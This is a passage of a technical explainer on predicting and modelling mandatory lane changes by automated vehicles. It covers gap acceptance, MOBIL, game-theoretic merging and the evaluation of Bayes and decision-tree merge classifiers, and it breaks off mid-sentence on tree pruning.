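# Mandatory lane changes by automated vehicles: predicting merges, estimating their risk and judging the classifiers

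## What a mandatory lane change is and what has to be predicted

A mandatory lane change is one that a vehicle must make to follow its route or stay on the road. Drivers make one when they join a motorway from a ramp, move across to reach an exit, or have to leave a lane that ends or is closed by roadworks. Traffic engineers have modelled the manoeuvre since the 1960s, mostly to simulate traffic. More recently, they have trained machine learning models on recordings of past merges to identify which situations led drivers to change lane and to predict what will happen in new ones.

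A car, the merging vehicle, has just come down an on-ramp into dense traffic. It is travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) on an auxiliary lane, an extra lane that runs beside the motorway for 200 metres and then ends. The driver has 60 metres of it left. In the neighbouring lane, called the target lane, the lead vehicle is 9 metres ahead of the car at 12 metres per second, and the lag vehicle is 5 metres behind the car at 11 metres per second. These distances are the lead gap and the lag gap. Before moving over, the driver has to judge both gaps large enough, which traffic engineers call gap acceptance.

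The speeds matter as much as the distances. The lead vehicle is 2 metres per second faster than the car, so the lead gap grows by 2 metres every second. The lag vehicle is 1 metre per second faster, so the lag gap shrinks by 1 metre every second. In three seconds the lead gap will be 15 metres and the lag gap 2 metres. In five seconds the lag vehicle will be level with the car, and the driver will need another gap behind it with only 10 metres of lane left. Braking to 6 metres per second would make the remaining lane last ten seconds instead of six, but the lag vehicle would then close at 5 metres per second, and the car would have to enter a stream moving about twice as fast as it is.

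If the same car were in an ordinary through lane behind a slow lorry, with the same two vehicles beside it and the same gaps and speeds, its driver could let the lag vehicle go by and wait for as long as necessary. A lane change in this situation is discretionary, because the driver would make it for speed or comfort and could omit it. Wang and Gao (2025), in *Lane Change Inconsistencies in the highD Dataset*, also distinguish the two kinds by motive. They say drivers make discretionary changes because the other lane looks better, and mandatory ones because of an obstruction downstream or an upcoming manoeuvre that requires a different lane. The online modelling guide *Lane Changing* lists triggers for mandatory changes: a vehicle may be on an acceleration lane, in the wrong lane for its next turn, in a lane that ends or is blocked ahead, or outside a special lane, such as a carpool lane,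 that it ought to be in.

At exits, the line between mandatory and discretionary lane changes is less sharp than these definitions suggest. Wang, Ramezani and Levinson (2024), in *How Mandatory Are "Mandatory" Lane Changes?*, used a mathematical model and GPS records from the Minneapolis–St. Paul area to estimate how much time and distance a driver loses by missing a motorway exit. Because the losses were small, they propose a third category, the "expedient" lane change, for cases where a driver can sensibly give up and take a later exit. Drivers who do intend to take an exit sometimes overtake before moving towards it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Lane-Changing Behavior in Freeway Off-Ramp Areas*, studied 433 lane changes near exits around Shanghai, recorded by instrumented cars that volunteers drove in daily life. Drivers were more likely to change to the left, away from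 the exit, when they were further from it or when there was a heavy vehicle ahead in the right-hand lane. A driver at the end of an auxiliary lane has no such freedom and must merge or stop.

In the United States, 556,309 vehicles were merging or changing lanes when they crashed in 2023, according to police reports. That is 5.7% of all vehicles in one- and two-vehicle crashes, according to *Traffic Safety Facts 2023*, the statistical yearbook of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The share is 6.6% in crashes that only damaged property and 1.7% in fatal ones. Of the year's 5.79 million or so one- and two-vehicle crashes, between 4.8% and 9.6% involved a merging or lane-changing vehicle, depending on how often both vehicles were changing lanes. The true figure is probably close to 9.6%, since two vehicles seldom move into each other. These figures cover both mandatory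 and discretionary changes, on city streets as well as motorways. Some research papers give much larger numbers. *Lane-Aware Graph Attention Network for Multi-Vehicle Trajectory Prediction in Expressway Merge Zones* (2026), for example, attributes 75% of traffic accidents to lane-change errors, citing an earlier paper. The US data do not support a share that large.

### Three jobs for one prediction

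Engineers want to predict merges for three purposes, and which mistake is dangerous depends on the purpose. A false merge is a prediction of "merge" when the recorded driver did not merge, and a missed merge is a prediction of "do not merge" when the driver did.

One purpose of prediction is to foresee what another driver will do. If the lag vehicle in the example is an automated car, it has to anticipate whether the car on the auxiliary lane will merge ahead of it. *Lane Change Intention Prediction of two distinct Populations using a Transformer* (2025) addresses this kind of task, using another vehicle's recorded motion to predict whether it will move left, move right or keep its lane within a set number of seconds. The prediction horizon is how long before the manoeuvre the prediction is made. For this purpose, a missed merge is the dangerous error, because the automated car carries on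 at speed into a space that another car is about to occupy. A falsely predicted merge makes it slow down for a car that never arrives, which wastes time and may annoy or surprise the driver behind.

Edara, Hou and Sun (2013), in *Analysis of Driver Merging Behavior at Lane Drops on Freeways*, designed a system to tell drivers on an ending lane which gaps were safe. If it recommends a gap that is too small, the driver may take it and collide with the lag vehicle. If it rejects a good gap, they argue, the driver loses an opportunity but is no less safe. That is right for one second of advice with plenty of lane left. It is harder to accept over the last 60 metres, where each gap the system rejects leaves less road, and a driver who runs out has to stop and then enter moving traffic from a standstill.

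Some assistance systems instead predict the driver's intention. The system in *A Lane Change Assistance System* (2024) infers from the car's own motion that its driver is about to change lane, so that the assistance can take this into account. It uses a method that had reached an accuracy of over 99% in its designers' earlier comparisons. That figure measures how well the method recognises the driver's intention, and a driver may intend to enter a gap that is far too small.

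The most demanding purpose is to decide for an automated vehicle. An automated driving system is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task within its permitted conditions, so nobody checks its decision before the wheels turn. A false merge is the dangerous error here too, because it can send the vehicle into an occupied or closing gap. But a missed merge is more serious than in an advisory system, since no driver can overrule a vehicle that keeps refusing usable gaps until its lane ends. Recordings of human drivers are the obvious evidence for predicting what another driver will do, but they are only indirect evidence of whether an automated vehicle can merge safely itself.

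### How a classifier learns to say "merge"

Most of the programs that make these predictions are classifiers. A classifier takes a set of numbers that describe a situation (the inputs) and returns one answer from a fixed list (the classes). Edara and colleagues built one that takes five inputs: the speed of the lead vehicle minus that of the merging vehicle, the same difference for the lag vehicle, the lead gap, the lag gap, and the distance the merging vehicle has covered since the start of its lane. For the car in the example, these are 2 m/s, 1 m/s, 9 m, 5 m and 140 m. The two classes are merge and non-merge.

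The examples from which a classifier learns come from trajectory data, which are the positions of every vehicle on a stretch of road, recorded many times a second. Three public collections recur in this field:

- NGSIM (Next Generation Simulation) is a US government dataset with 45 minutes of traffic from each of two congested freeways, US-101 in Los Angeles and Interstate 80 in the San Francisco area, filmed in 2005.
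- highD consists of drone recordings of about 110,500 vehicles on six straight stretches of German motorway, with no ramps in view.
- exiD applies the same drone method to the ramps of seven German interchanges and covers about 69,000 vehicles.

The vehicle counts come from *Multi-Scenario Highway Lane-Change Intention Prediction* (2025). The highD dataset is the weakest of the three for mandatory lane changes because it lacks ramps, however good its measurements are.

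Each example then needs a label, which is the right answer for that example. Edara and colleagues looked at every vehicle on the auxiliary lane once a second. If it had begun to drift steadily towards the target lane, they labelled that second a merge, and otherwise a non-merge. A driver who waited four seconds before moving over therefore supplied several non-merges and one merge. The label records behaviour because positions do not reveal motives, which makes it hard to separate mandatory from discretionary changes. Jin, Knoop and colleagues (2018), in *Discretionary lane-changing behavior*, wanted only discretionary changes, so they discarded all of Interstate 80 and four of the eight camera views of US-101, the latter because they lay close to ramps. Even highD may contain mandatory changes. At its most heavily recorded site, Wang and Gao found that vehicles in one direction typically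 gained speed after changing lane while those in the other direction lost it, and they suspect that there is an exit just outside the camera's view.

From US-101 Edara and colleagues obtained 686 labelled moments. They used 80% of them as training data, from which the classifier learns, and held back the other 20% to check that it had not simply memorised its examples. The real examination was on test data, which play no part in the learning. They took 667 moments from Interstate 80, a different road, where drivers had merged 208 times and not merged 459 times. The percentages they report for their best classifier correspond to these counts:

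| | Classifier: "merge" | Classifier: "do not merge" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver merged | 165 | 43 (missed merges) | 208 |
| Driver did not merge | 26 (false merges) | 433 | 459 |

Accuracy is the share of all answers that match what the driver did, here 165 plus 433 out of 667, or 89.7%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that always answered "do not merge" would score 68.8%. Accuracy also counts the 26 false merges and the 43 missed merges equally, though they are not equally bad for any of the three purposes. Precision is the share of the classifier's "merge" answers for which the driver did merge, 165 out of 191, or 86.4%, and false merges lower it. Recall is the share of the drivers' merges that the classifier found, 165 out of 208, or 79.3%, and missed merges lower it. Precision is especially important for advising drivers, and recall for predicting that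 a car will cut in.

Researchers often combine precision and recall into the F1 score, which is twice their product divided by their sum and is high only when both are high. In the table, F1 is 0.83 for merges and 0.93 for non-merges. The plain average of the two, 0.88, is the macro F1. It gives each class the same weight, so it suits data in which lane changes are rare.

All these scores measure agreement with what the drivers on Interstate 80 did that afternoon, which does not show whether a gap was safe. A driver who did not merge may have been hesitant, polite or looking the wrong way, so some of the 26 false merges could have been good advice. In dense traffic a merging vehicle needs the cooperation of at least one vehicle behind it in the target lane, as Zhang and colleagues point out, so some of the 165 matching merges may have ended well only because the lag driver braked. Telling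 such cases apart requires a measure of danger such as time to collision, which is the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which it closes. For the lag vehicle in the opening example, that is 5 metres divided by 1 metre per second, or five seconds, but the "merge" or "non-merge" label does not include this information.

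## Rule-based and choice models of when a driver merges

A traffic simulation must determine several times a second whether each vehicle changes lane. The models traffic engineers wrote for this purpose are the baseline a learned predictor has to beat. They need little data, and an engineer can check every step by hand.

### The critical gap

The simplest model gives each driver a critical gap, the smallest gap they will accept. The driver merges as soon as the lead gap and the lag gap both exceed their critical values. Researchers cannot observe a critical gap directly, but they can infer a range for it. If a driver refuses a lag gap of 8 metres and then accepts one of 14 metres, the critical gap was between the two, provided that it stayed the same. Researchers in the 1960s and 1970s assumed that critical gaps follow some distribution across drivers, and fitted that distribution to the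 gaps that drivers had accepted and refused. Herman and Weiss assumed an exponential distribution in 1961, Drew and colleagues a lognormal one in 1967, and Miller a normal one in 1972. The choice matters most for small gaps, which are the dangerous ones. A lognormal distribution allows only positive critical gaps and makes values near zero rare, whereas a plain exponential distribution makes values near zero the most common, and a normal distribution gives a few drivers a negative critical gap, which is physically impossible.

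Simulators still use the lognormal form. In TransModeler, a commercial simulator, the critical lag gap is the exponential of a sum. The sum contains a constant, the effects of the lag vehicle's speed and of how much faster it is than the merging vehicle, and normally distributed terms for differences between drivers. *Comparative Evaluation of Fuzzy Inference System, Support Vector Machine and Multilayer Feed-Forward* (Balal and Cheu, 2018) tested this model as a source of real-time advice on discretionary lane changes, using 15 minutes of the NGSIM recording of US-101 in which 171 drivers changed lane. The advice matched what the driver did at 58.5% of the moments when a lane change began and at 66.7% of the other moments.

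That result deserves little weight. With Balal and Cheu's printed coefficients and speeds in metres per second, the car in the opening example would need a lag gap of about 21 kilometres. Yet their model recommended a lane change at a third of all moments, so some coefficient or unit must differ from what they used. The test design is also a problem, because most of the drivers were in through lanes and may not have wanted to leave them. A recommendation to use an ample gap therefore counted as an error whenever the driver stayed in lane. On an auxiliary lane every driver has to move over, so a refused gap is better evidence that the driver thought it too small.

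The most accurate model in the comparison also consisted of rules. Its 51 if–then statements used four distances, each classed as "close", "medium" or "far". The categories overlapped, so a gap could be partly close and partly medium. The model recommended moving at 82.5% of the moments when drivers changed lanes and staying at 99.5% of the others. But only 141 of its 1,161 recommendations to move coincided with a lane change, because moments without one were over a thousand times as common.

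A critical gap estimated from drivers measures what they tolerate, which may be less than what is safe. *Analytical Formulation of Autonomous Vehicle Freeway Merging Control with State-Dependent Discharge Rates* (Tang and Hu, 2025) derives one from braking instead. The lag gap must cover the lag driver's reaction time plus the time that driver needs to brake from motorway speed to a standstill. The lead gap must cover the merging vehicle's own stopping time. With a reaction time of 1 second, braking at 7 m/s², a motorway speed of 12 m/s and a merging speed of 10 m/s, the two vehicles in the target lane must be 1 + 1.7 + 1.4 = 4.1 seconds apart. In the opening example they are 19 metres apart, including 5 metres for the merging car itself, or about 1.7 seconds at their speeds.

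Tang and Hu also estimate how often a long enough gap occurs. If vehicles pass at random, the chance that any one gap is long enough is exp(−flow × required time). At 1,800 vehicles an hour, or one every two seconds, and a required time of 4.1 seconds, this is exp(−0.5 × 4.1), or about one gap in eight. They use this chance to weigh early merging against late merging. A driver who merges early is slower than the motorway traffic and makes more vehicles brake, while a driver who first gains speed has less lane left in which to find a gap. The assumption of random arrivals is weakest in dense traffic, where merging is hardest. Vehicles there follow one another at fairly regular distances, so long gaps are rarer than the formula implies.

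### Adding the end of the lane

A plain critical gap is the same with 200 metres of lane left as with 20. Gipps's 1986 model for city streets added the driver's route and made the gap check the last step, after the simulated driver has a reason to change lane and has chosen a lane. Jin and colleagues describe the same order for rule-based models in general. *Predicting highway lane-changing maneuvers* (Khelfa, Ba and Tordeux, 2022) lists safe gaps, speed, the driver's intended turn, fixed obstacles, and lanes with buses or heavy vehicles among the considerations in Gipps's model.

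The distance to the turn determines which of these factors matter. A distant turn has no influence. At a middle distance, the driver no longer moves away from the turning lane to gain speed. Close to the turn, the driver cares only about reaching the correct lane and accepts harder braking to get there. Simulators still use this last idea. In Vissim, the braking that a simulated driver accepts in a necessary lane change depends on the distance left before an emergency stop, according to PTV Group's manual page *Decision models for lane changes*.

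Gipps's hierarchy captures urgency, but in steps. The driver's priorities change abruptly from one zone to the next, and a mandatory motive either overrides a discretionary one or has no effect on it. Schakel, Knoop and van Arem (2012), in *LMRS*, criticise earlier models for this lack of a trade-off, and replace the zones with a continuous "desire" to leave the lane:

desire = the largest of 1 − x/(n·x₀), 1 − t/(n·t₀) and 0

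Here x is the remaining distance, t is the remaining time at the present speed, n is the number of lane changes still to make, and x₀ and t₀ are the distance and time at which the driver begins to want to change lanes. With illustrative values of 300 metres for x₀ and 40 seconds for t₀, the car at 10 m/s with 60 metres left has 6 seconds, so the distance term is 0.80, the time term is 0.85, and the desire is the larger of the two, 0.85. At the start of the 200-metre lane it was 0.50. At low speeds the distance term is larger, so a driver queueing 60 metres from the end still has a desire of 0.80, however much time is left.

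The model adds this desire to the driver's desires to gain speed and keep right. When those conflict with the route, the model gives them less weight as the need to follow the route becomes more urgent, and eventually none. Schakel and colleagues fitted the model to vehicle counts and speeds from road detectors, and it reproduced how traffic divides between lanes and when congestion begins. Such data can validate a motorway simulation, but they do not record individual merges, so they cannot show whether the model correctly predicts when a particular driver merges.

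### Random utility and the logit formula

Two drivers in identical positions may act differently. Random-utility models, which economists developed for choices such as bus or car, allow for this. Each option has a utility, a number for how attractive it is to the driver, who takes the option with the highest. Researchers can compute one part of the utility from their measurements. They treat the rest as random. If V is the computed part, and if the random parts are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail), the probability of choosing option i has a simple form, the logit formula:

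P(i) = exp(Vᵢ) / [sum of exp(V) over all the options]

With two options, merging and waiting, this becomes P(merge) = 1 / (1 + exp(V_wait − V_merge)). The probability of merging is 50% when the two utilities are equal and 88% when V_merge is 2 higher than V_wait.

Ahmed and colleagues applied the idea to lane changes in 1996. As Zhang and colleagues summarise it, the driver decides whether to consider a lane change, chooses left or right, and then looks for an acceptable gap. Researchers can observe only the completed lane change, so they have to infer the earlier steps. Ahmed's 1999 doctoral thesis extended the mandatory part of the model to congested traffic, where drivers force their way in because there are no normal gaps. Toledo later combined mandatory and discretionary motives in a single utility.

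Zhang and colleagues, who followed Ahmed and Toledo, estimated the weight of remaining distance, one of the terms in V, from 319 of their lane changes near Shanghai exits. The driver could change left, away from the exit, or right, towards it. Each extra metre before the exit added 0.003 to the utility of going left, so 500 metres added 1.5 and multiplied the odds of a left change by about 4.5. All else equal, a driver with a 20% chance of going left at 1,000 metres from the exit would have a 5% chance at 500 metres. A heavy vehicle ahead in the right-hand lane added 1.8 to the utility of going left, as much as about 600 metres of extra distance. Each further lane change that the driver still had to make subtracted about 2.0. The great merit of the approach is that its coefficients measure different influences, such as a truck ahead and the distance to the exit, on the same scale.

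The model matched 86% of the drivers' choices, but the sample had relatively few left changes, so always predicting a right change would also have scored well. The gap to the lag vehicle had no significant effect, which surprised the researchers. One likely reason is that they studied only completed lane changes, so the data had no rejected gaps to compare with the accepted ones. The model therefore predicts the direction of a lane change, but not whether a driver will make one at a given moment.

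A logit model suits simulation because its output is a probability. The program draws a random number for each vehicle to decide whether it merges, and over thousands of vehicles the correct proportion merge. Knowing that 60% of drivers in the same position would merge is little help to a driver at the end of a ramp. The model can still serve as a classifier if the user sets a probability above which it returns "merge", and it is a common baseline for machine learning in that role.

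### MOBIL

Kesting, Treiber and Helbing published MOBIL ("minimizing overall braking induced by lane changes") in 2007. Khelfa and colleagues, who used it as a benchmark for classifiers of discretionary lane changes, call it the most widely used approach to simulating traffic on several lanes. *FORESEE* (2026), a proposal for cooperative lane changes by automated vehicles, still uses it as the reference model. MOBIL compares accelerations with and without the lane change, using a car-following model, which is a formula for how hard a driver accelerates or brakes behind the vehicle ahead. It has no gap table of its own.

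The usual car-following formula is the Intelligent Driver Model. Treiber and Kesting (2010), in *An Open-Source Microscopic Traffic Simulator*, give it as

acceleration = a·[1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (D/s)²], where D = s₀ + v·T + v·Δv / (2√(a·b))

In this formula, v is the driver's speed, s is the gap to the vehicle ahead, Δv is the speed at which that gap closes, and D is the driver's desired gap. For a "normal" driver, Kesting, Treiber and Helbing (2008), in *Agents for Traffic Simulation*, set the desired speed v₀ to 120 km/h, the time gap T to 1.5 seconds, the standstill distance s₀ to 2 metres, the maximum acceleration a to 1.4 m/s² and the comfortable braking b to 2 m/s².

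MOBIL then applies two tests. The safety criterion is that the lag vehicle must not have to brake harder than a limit, about 4 m/s². The incentive criterion is

(own gain) + p × (gain of the neighbours) > threshold

Each gain is the acceleration after the lane change minus the acceleration before it. The neighbours are the new and old followers. The politeness factor p is 0 for a selfish driver and 1 for a driver who gives other people's braking the same weight as their own.

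In the opening example, the safety criterion rules out the merge. After merging, the lag vehicle would be doing 11 m/s, 5 metres behind a car doing 10 m/s. Its driver's desired gap would be 2 + 16.5 + 3.3 = 21.8 metres. The formula gives braking of about 25 m/s², far more than the roughly 9 m/s² a car can manage. Treiber and Kesting acknowledge that drivers in this model overreact when another vehicle cuts in closely, so the figure does not predict what the lag driver would do, but it is still well over the criterion's limit. At these speeds the merge becomes permissible when the lag gap reaches 11.1 metres.

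Suppose the lag gap is 12 metres and everything else is unchanged. The end of the car's present lane can be treated as a stationary vehicle 60 metres ahead, as Kesting and colleagues treat a red light. No vehicle follows on the auxiliary lane. The accelerations are as follows.

| | If the car stays | If the car merges | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging car | +0.53 m/s² | −0.71 m/s² | −1.25 m/s² |
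| Lag vehicle | +0.90 m/s² | −3.23 m/s² | −4.14 m/s² |

The safety criterion is now met, since 3.23 is less than 4. With a politeness factor of 0.2, however, the incentive is −1.25 − 0.83 = −2.08 m/s², below the usual threshold of about +0.2, so MOBIL keeps the car in a lane that ends in six seconds. If the car kept its speed and the same gap stayed open beside it, the incentive would pass the threshold only when about 31 metres of lane remained.

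This happens because the incentive criterion covers only the acceleration of the next moment. Treiber and Kesting's version adds a constant bias for countries where drivers must keep right, which makes changes to the left harder to justify and changes to the right easier. The bias can also represent a mandatory change if it favours the target lane by more than about 2.3 m/s² here. Kesting and colleagues instead apply the incentive criterion only to discretionary changes, so a mandatory change depends on the safety criterion alone.

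The safety criterion improves on a fixed critical gap by responding to speed. The smallest permissible lag gap would fall from 11.1 to 7.8 metres if the merging car accelerated to 12 m/s, and would rise to 17.8 metres if the driver braked to 6 m/s to gain time before the lane ended.

The smallest lag gap also depends on the lag vehicle's driver. With Kesting and colleagues' parameters, it is 8.2 metres at the original speeds for an aggressive driver and 13.1 metres for a timid one. A simulation programmer assigns these parameters and so knows them exactly, whereas an automated vehicle on a real ramp cannot observe them directly. Its designers could always assume a timid driver, but in dense traffic this would leave many cars stranded at the end of the lane.

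Kesting and colleagues point out that MOBIL rules out crashes from lane changes as long as the car-following model is crash-free. This applies to simulated drivers, who in the basic model have no reaction time and always brake as the formula prescribes, so a simulation with few collisions is no evidence that the same merges would be safe on a road. Treiber and Kesting also deliberately leave all preparation out of MOBIL, including the stages in which a driver picks a gap further back and adjusts speed to meet it. Those stages are the part of the task that matters for the car in the example. Vissim has a separate decision model for automated vehicles, but according to PTV Group's *How the Automatic Lane Change (ALC) Decision Model works*, it does not apply to mandatory lane changes.

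### Merging as a game

In MOBIL, the lag driver reacts to a merge but takes no part in the decision. On a real ramp, the lag driver may slow down to let the car in or close up to keep it out, and each driver's best action depends on the other's. Kita modelled this in 1999 as a game between a merging driver and a through driver. In the invented example below, the first number in each cell is the merging driver's payoff and the second is the lag driver's.

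| | Lag driver yields | Lag driver keeps speed |
|---|---|---|
| Merging driver merges now | 3, 1 | −10, −10 |
| Merging driver waits | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither driver can gain by changing alone. This game has two. Either the merging driver goes and the lag driver yields, or the merging driver waits and the lag driver carries on. The theory does not determine which will occur, and if each driver expects the equilibrium that suits him or her, they collide. Merging has a higher expected payoff than waiting only if the merging driver believes the chance that the lag driver yields exceeds 10/13, or 77%. Waiting becomes worse when the lane is about to end, and if its payoff falls from 0 to −4, the threshold drops to 46%. This explains why drivers become bolder near the end of a ramp even when the gap has not changed.

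A Stackelberg game removes the ambiguity by letting one driver commit first. If the merging driver signals and starts to drift across, the lag driver's best reply is to yield, but if the lag driver accelerates first, the merging driver's best reply is to wait. *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (Lin and Tian, 2025) surveys on-ramp models of both kinds, including one that makes the automated vehicle the leader in dense traffic and others that treat congested merging as a Nash game.

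Several of the surveyed models relax the assumption that drivers calculate perfectly. One uses quantal response equilibrium, in which drivers usually pick the better action but make errors. Its standard form uses the logit formula with payoffs in place of V. In level-k models, a driver reasons only a step or two ahead about what the other expects. Other models give each driver a social preference angle φ and weight the driver's own reward by cos φ and the other's by sin φ. Dividing the weighted sum by cos φ gives MOBIL's incentive rule with a politeness factor of tan φ, so a factor of 0.2 corresponds to an angle of about 11 degrees.

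The difficulty with game-theoretic models is determining the payoffs. A game with complete information assumes that each driver knows the other's payoffs. An engineer who simulates both drivers can specify them, but an automated vehicle would have to estimate a stranger's payoffs in the few seconds when the vehicles are side by side. In a Stackelberg model, it must also solve the other driver's problem within its own, a nested calculation that Lin and Tian describe as demanding in real time. Researchers have begun to learn payoffs from recorded trajectories, which makes the model a hybrid of game theory and machine learning.

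### Forced and cooperative merges

The models so far, apart from the game-theoretic ones, take the gap as given. Hidas (2005) studied how the gap between the lead and lag vehicles changes during a merge in merging and weaving traffic. In a free merge, it hardly changes. In a cooperative merge, the lag driver makes room, so the gap widens before the merging vehicle enters and shrinks afterwards. In a forced merge, the gap stays constant or shrinks until the vehicle enters, then widens because the lag driver has to brake. Choudhury and colleagues (2007) classed half of the lane changes at the end of an on-ramp as forced.

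Schakel and colleagues built cooperation into their desire scale. With a mild desire, the simulated driver changes lane only if a gap happens to be there. With a stronger one, the driver matches speed with a vehicle in the target lane to line up with a gap. Above a third threshold, the vehicle behind that gap begins to open it. They cite observations at an on-ramp where no merging vehicle was overtaken by more than one vehicle, which suggests that drivers there did let others in. The model assumes that drivers can tell when someone else's desire has passed the third threshold. A simulated vehicle can read that value directly from another vehicle, but a real driver has to infer it from a turn signal, a drift towards the lane marking or a matched speed.

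Some models also include relaxation, in which drivers accept a very short following distance after a merge and gradually restore it. Models without it can accept small gaps only by allowing hard braking, and Schakel and colleagues consider MOBIL's limit of 4 m/s² rather high. The Shanghai data support their view. Zhang and colleagues divided the lag vehicle's loss of speed by the duration of each lane change, and the 85th percentile was about 1.3 m/s² whether drivers moved to a faster or a slower lane. That is about a third of MOBIL's limit. However, it is an average over the whole manoeuvre, so the hardest braking will have been sharper, and drivers at an exit may be gentler than drivers at the end of a ramp.

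Cooperation complicates learning from recordings because observations contain "no reasoning, only events", as TU Delft's lecture slides *Lateral driving behaviour* put it. In the opening example, the space between the lead and lag vehicles grows by 1 metre every second. By Hidas's criterion, that would look like the start of a cooperative merge, but the space grows only because the lead vehicle is pulling away. Distinguishing cooperation from this case requires the lag vehicle's speed over the seconds before the merge, which a single snapshot of gaps and speed differences does not include.

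## Training a Bayes classifier and a decision tree, and pricing their errors

Rule-based and choice models fix the form of a driver's decision in advance and use data only to fill in a few numbers. Edara and colleagues let the data determine the form too, by training a Bayes classifier and a decision tree on the recorded merges from US-101 and combining the two. They then made the combined classifier more cautious by raising the cost ratio, which is how many times more heavily a false merge counts than a missed one. The journal version, *Modeling Mandatory Lane Changing Using Bayes Classifier and Decision Trees* (Hou, Edara and Sun, 2014), is still cited, for example in *A Survey on Data-Driven Modeling of Human Drivers' Lane-Changing Decisions* (2025). The study uses only five inputs and prints its whole tree, weights and coefficients, so a reader can check most of its claims by hand.

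The 686 moments from US-101 consist of 313 merges and 373 non-merges. The researchers trained on 557 of them (257 merges and 300 non-merges) and held back 129. They sampled once a second because this gave similar numbers of both classes, so the balance depends on the sampling interval as well as the drivers' behavior.

Both roads were congested or close to it. Average speeds over 15 minutes ranged from 9.7 to 12.6 m/s on US-101 and from 7.8 to 9.9 m/s on Interstate 80, the test road. The data therefore contain no merges at free motorway speed, and the lag gaps that drivers accept at 35 km/h cannot be used to predict those they would accept at 110 km/h.

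### Comparing distances to recorded merges

A Bayes classifier estimates how probable each class is, given the inputs. If x stands for the five inputs of the present situation, Bayes' theorem gives

P(merge | x) = p(x | merge) × P(merge) / p(x)

P(merge) is the share of merges among all the examples. The density p(x | merge) measures how often merging drivers were in a situation like x. The formula for non-merges has the same denominator, p(x), so p(x) drops out of the comparison between the two probabilities.

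The densities are the difficult part. Edara and colleagues estimate them from nearest neighbours, which requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution. Each training example is a point in a space with five dimensions, one for each input. Starting from the present situation, the program expands a sphere until it contains k merge examples. If there are N₁ merge examples in total and the sphere has volume V₁, the density of merges is k/(N₁V₁). P(merge) is N₁/N, where N is the number of examples of both classes. The product is

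k/(N₁V₁) × N₁/N = k/(N·V₁)

A second sphere, expanded until it contains k non-merge examples, has volume V₂ and gives k/(N·V₂). The two probabilities are therefore in the ratio V₂/V₁. The volume of a five-dimensional sphere grows with the fifth power of its radius, so

P(merge | x) / P(non-merge | x) = (r₂/r₁)⁵

where r₁ is the distance to the k-th nearest merge and r₂ the distance to the k-th nearest non-merge.

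The costs come in at the last step. Answering "merge" risks a false merge, and its expected cost is the cost of a false merge times P(non-merge | x). Answering "do not merge" has an expected cost equal to the cost of a missed merge times P(merge | x). The classifier picks the cheaper answer, which gives the rule

merge if (r₂/r₁)⁵ > cost ratio

The researchers used k = 3. Suppose that the third-nearest merge is at distance 2.0 and the third-nearest non-merge at 2.4. Then r₂/r₁ is 1.2, its fifth power is 2.49, and the probability of a merge is 2.49/3.49, or 71%. At a cost ratio of c, the classifier returns "merge" only if this probability is above c/(1 + c), which is 50% for a ratio of 1, 67% for 2 and 83% for 5. It therefore returns "merge" at a ratio of 1 or 2 and "do not merge" at 5. Elkan (2001) points out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that it can be right to act on the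 less probable class, and gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment although it is most likely legitimate.

These probabilities are rough because the radii are raised to the fifth power. A cost ratio of 2 requires r₂ to exceed r₁ by 15%, and a ratio of 5 requires 38%. With k = 3, each radius depends on the position of a single example. If that example were 10% further away, the odds would change by a factor of 1.6.

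### What the weights mean

A difference of 1 m/s is not comparable to a difference of 1 metre, so Edara and colleagues multiply each squared difference by a weight before adding them up to measure distance in this space. They took the weights from a support vector machine, which finds the boundary that separates two classes with the widest margin. Domeniconi, Gunopulos and Peng (2005) proposed this technique in *Large Margin Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* so that the weights could vary across the space, because nearest-neighbour methods become biased when there are few examples and many inputs. Edara and colleagues' weights do not vary, because they used a flat boundary, which has the same slope everywhere.

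They rank the inputs' importance by weight, with the lead vehicle's relative speed at the top and the distance along the lane at the bottom. That ranking requires inputs on a common scale, and they mention no scaling. Without scaling, inputs with smaller values get larger coefficients, and the course notebook *Getting familiar with scikit-learn* warns that such coefficients are hard to compare. Relative speeds here are a few metres per second, whereas distances along the lane run to hundreds of metres. The table converts each weight into the difference in its input that adds as much to the distance as 1 m/s of relative lead speed, assuming metres and metres per second throughout.

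| Input | Weight | Equivalent difference |
|---|---|---|
| Lead vehicle's relative speed | 0.7243 | 1 m/s |
| Lag vehicle's relative speed | 0.2449 | 1.7 m/s |
| Lead gap | 0.0292 | 5 m |
| Lag gap | 0.0012 | 25 m |
| Distance along the lane | 0.0005 | 38 m |

By this measure, two otherwise identical situations 100 metres apart on the auxiliary lane differ as much as two whose relative lead speeds differ by 2.6 m/s, so distance along the lane matters. The two speed differences also cannot vary independently, because both contain the merging vehicle's own speed. According to *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models*, part of the documentation for the scikit-learn software library, a coefficient describes the effect of one input while the others stay fixed.

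The units are uncertain. Edara and colleagues label the lead gap in metres but describe it in feet, mix metres per second and feet per second in the same way, and give the lag gap only in feet. If the lag gap entered the calculation in feet, the 25 in the table would mean 25 feet, or about 7.6 metres, and its importance would look quite different.

The classifier may still be sound. The researchers tried four ways of turning the coefficients into weights and got the best results by squaring them, which is the only one of the four that makes the units cancel out. Measuring a gap in feet instead of metres makes every difference 3.28 times larger and the coefficient 3.28 times smaller, so their product is unchanged, apart from any effect of the units on how the support vector machine fits its boundary.

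### Growing a tree and cutting it back

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, each comparing one input with a threshold. The answers lead along branches to an end node labelled merge or non-merge. To grow the tree, the program tries every input and threshold and keeps the question that best separates merges from non-merges. It then repeats the search within each of the two resulting groups.

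Edara and colleagues measure the mixture in a group by its entropy. If a share p of its examples are merges,

entropy = −p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 0 when all examples belong to one class and 1 when the classes are equally common. The full training set, with 257 merges out of 557, has an entropy of 0.996. In an invented example, a group has 50 merges and 50 non-merges, and the question "is the lead gap at least 7.6 metres?" puts 45 merges and 15 non-merges on one side and 5 merges and 35 non-merges on the other. The two sides have entropies of 0.81 and 0.54, which average 0.70 when weighted by size, so the question reduces the entropy by 0.30. The program chooses the question that reduces entropy most and stops dividing a group once more than 90% of it belongs to one class.

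This produced a tree with 62 end nodes, many of them fitted to accidents of the training data. The researchers therefore pruned it, by minimising

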